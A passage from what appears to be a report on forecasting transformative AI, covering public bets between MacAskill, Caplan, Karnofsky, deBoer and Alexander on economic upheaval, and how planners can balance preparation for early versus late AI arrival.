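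The four-to-one odds imply a 20% chance of explosive growth. But if MacAskill's side expected a dollar to be worth only half as much to them after such growth, the bet would make financial sense only if they put the chance at 33% or more. His own winnings would go to a charity, where they might keep more of their value. The participants have put no money aside, so the bet also relies on their reputations.

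*My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes Bryan Caplan's bet with Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically but doesn't know whether for better or worse. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, by the end of 2044, Caplan finds it plausible that the economy met one of the bet's conditions for dramatic change in at least one year. Karnofsky's position covers change in either direction, but it is a fair hedge because he loses if the economy stays ordinary.

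### DeBoer's offer to Alexander

In February 2026, deBoer offered to bet Alexander $5,000 that the American economy would still be normal on 14 February 2029. The prediction site Manifold's page on the proposed bet, *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, lists 17 conditions that must all hold for deBoer to win. For example, unemployment must be no higher than 18%, output must be no more than 30% below or 35% above its February 2026 level, and no official occupational category may have lost half its jobs.

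Traders on the site gave deBoer a 61% chance, close to Kling's estimate. Some found this far too low, because the limits are so wide. Labour productivity could grow by 6% a year, more than four times its average over the past decade, and deBoer would still win. But all 17 conditions must hold. If each had a 97% chance of holding and they were independent, he would win only 60% of the time. The weakest condition is the one on occupations. If it covers narrow categories, deBoer could lose because translators had lost half their jobs, even if no other occupation had changed.

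Alexander replied that his median for AGI was in the early 2030s and that the economic effects might take a few more years. He offered the same bet for 2036. The two had not agreed on terms by 18 February, when TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026) reported that deBoer saw the reply as a retreat from an extravagant claim to a safer one.

That charge is unfair if Alexander's stated beliefs are sincere. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance by 2034 should expect to lose an even-money bet on economic upheaval by early 2029. But declining such a bet shows only that Alexander put the chance of upheaval by then below 50%. DeBoer could have learned more by asking what odds Alexander would accept for 2029. If Alexander thought the chance was 20%, he should have been willing to risk $1,000 to win more than $4,000.

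### Acting and warning before anyone knows

People who have to plan can't wait for these bets to settle. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast implied a 28% chance of TED-AI during the current American presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later. The next term was the most likely, but anyone who planned only for that term would have ignored the other 65% of the probability.

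This is the main argument for plans that suit a broad range of dates. Some useful projects take years, such as writing a book, training researchers or founding an organisation. If a book needs five years to have an effect and there is a one in five chance that a takeoff makes it irrelevant first, it keeps 80% of its expected value. If writing the book was clearly someone's best option before they considered timelines, it may well still be their best option. A plan that depends on today's officials might be useless by 2035, because the leading companies, the main AI methods and the politics could all be different by then.

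The reply is that short timelines deserve more weight than their probability alone would give them. Few people are preparing for an early takeoff, those who are can plan around companies and governments that already exist, and the danger is probably greater if AI arrives before anyone is ready. At a 28% chance of early arrival, work that helps only if AI comes early has to do about 2.6 times as much good in that case as long-term work does if AI comes late. If the early work also does half as much good as long-term work if AI comes late, the figure falls to about 1.3. That is a modest requirement, and some safety measures built for 2028 should still be useful in 2035.

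Long-term work can have a large effect, because the people it trains go on to train others. AI governance was barely a field ten years ago and now has hundreds of practitioners. Extra work on preparing for an early takeoff becomes less valuable as more people do it. The right balance between the two therefore depends on who is planning. Most governments have done little about an early takeoff, so they should give it more weight than its probability alone suggests. An AI safety organisation whose staff all focus on the next two years would probably gain more from starting work that would produce results in ten.

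People who warn the public about an early takeoff can give three dates, each with a probability, without calling an early takeoff likely. The forecaster in the first table of this report could say that an SAR has a one in four chance of arriving by the middle of 2028, an even chance by late 2030 and a three in four chance by the end of 2035. Most listeners can follow that, and if no SAR has arrived by the middle of 2028, the forecaster can show that they gave that outcome a 75% chance.
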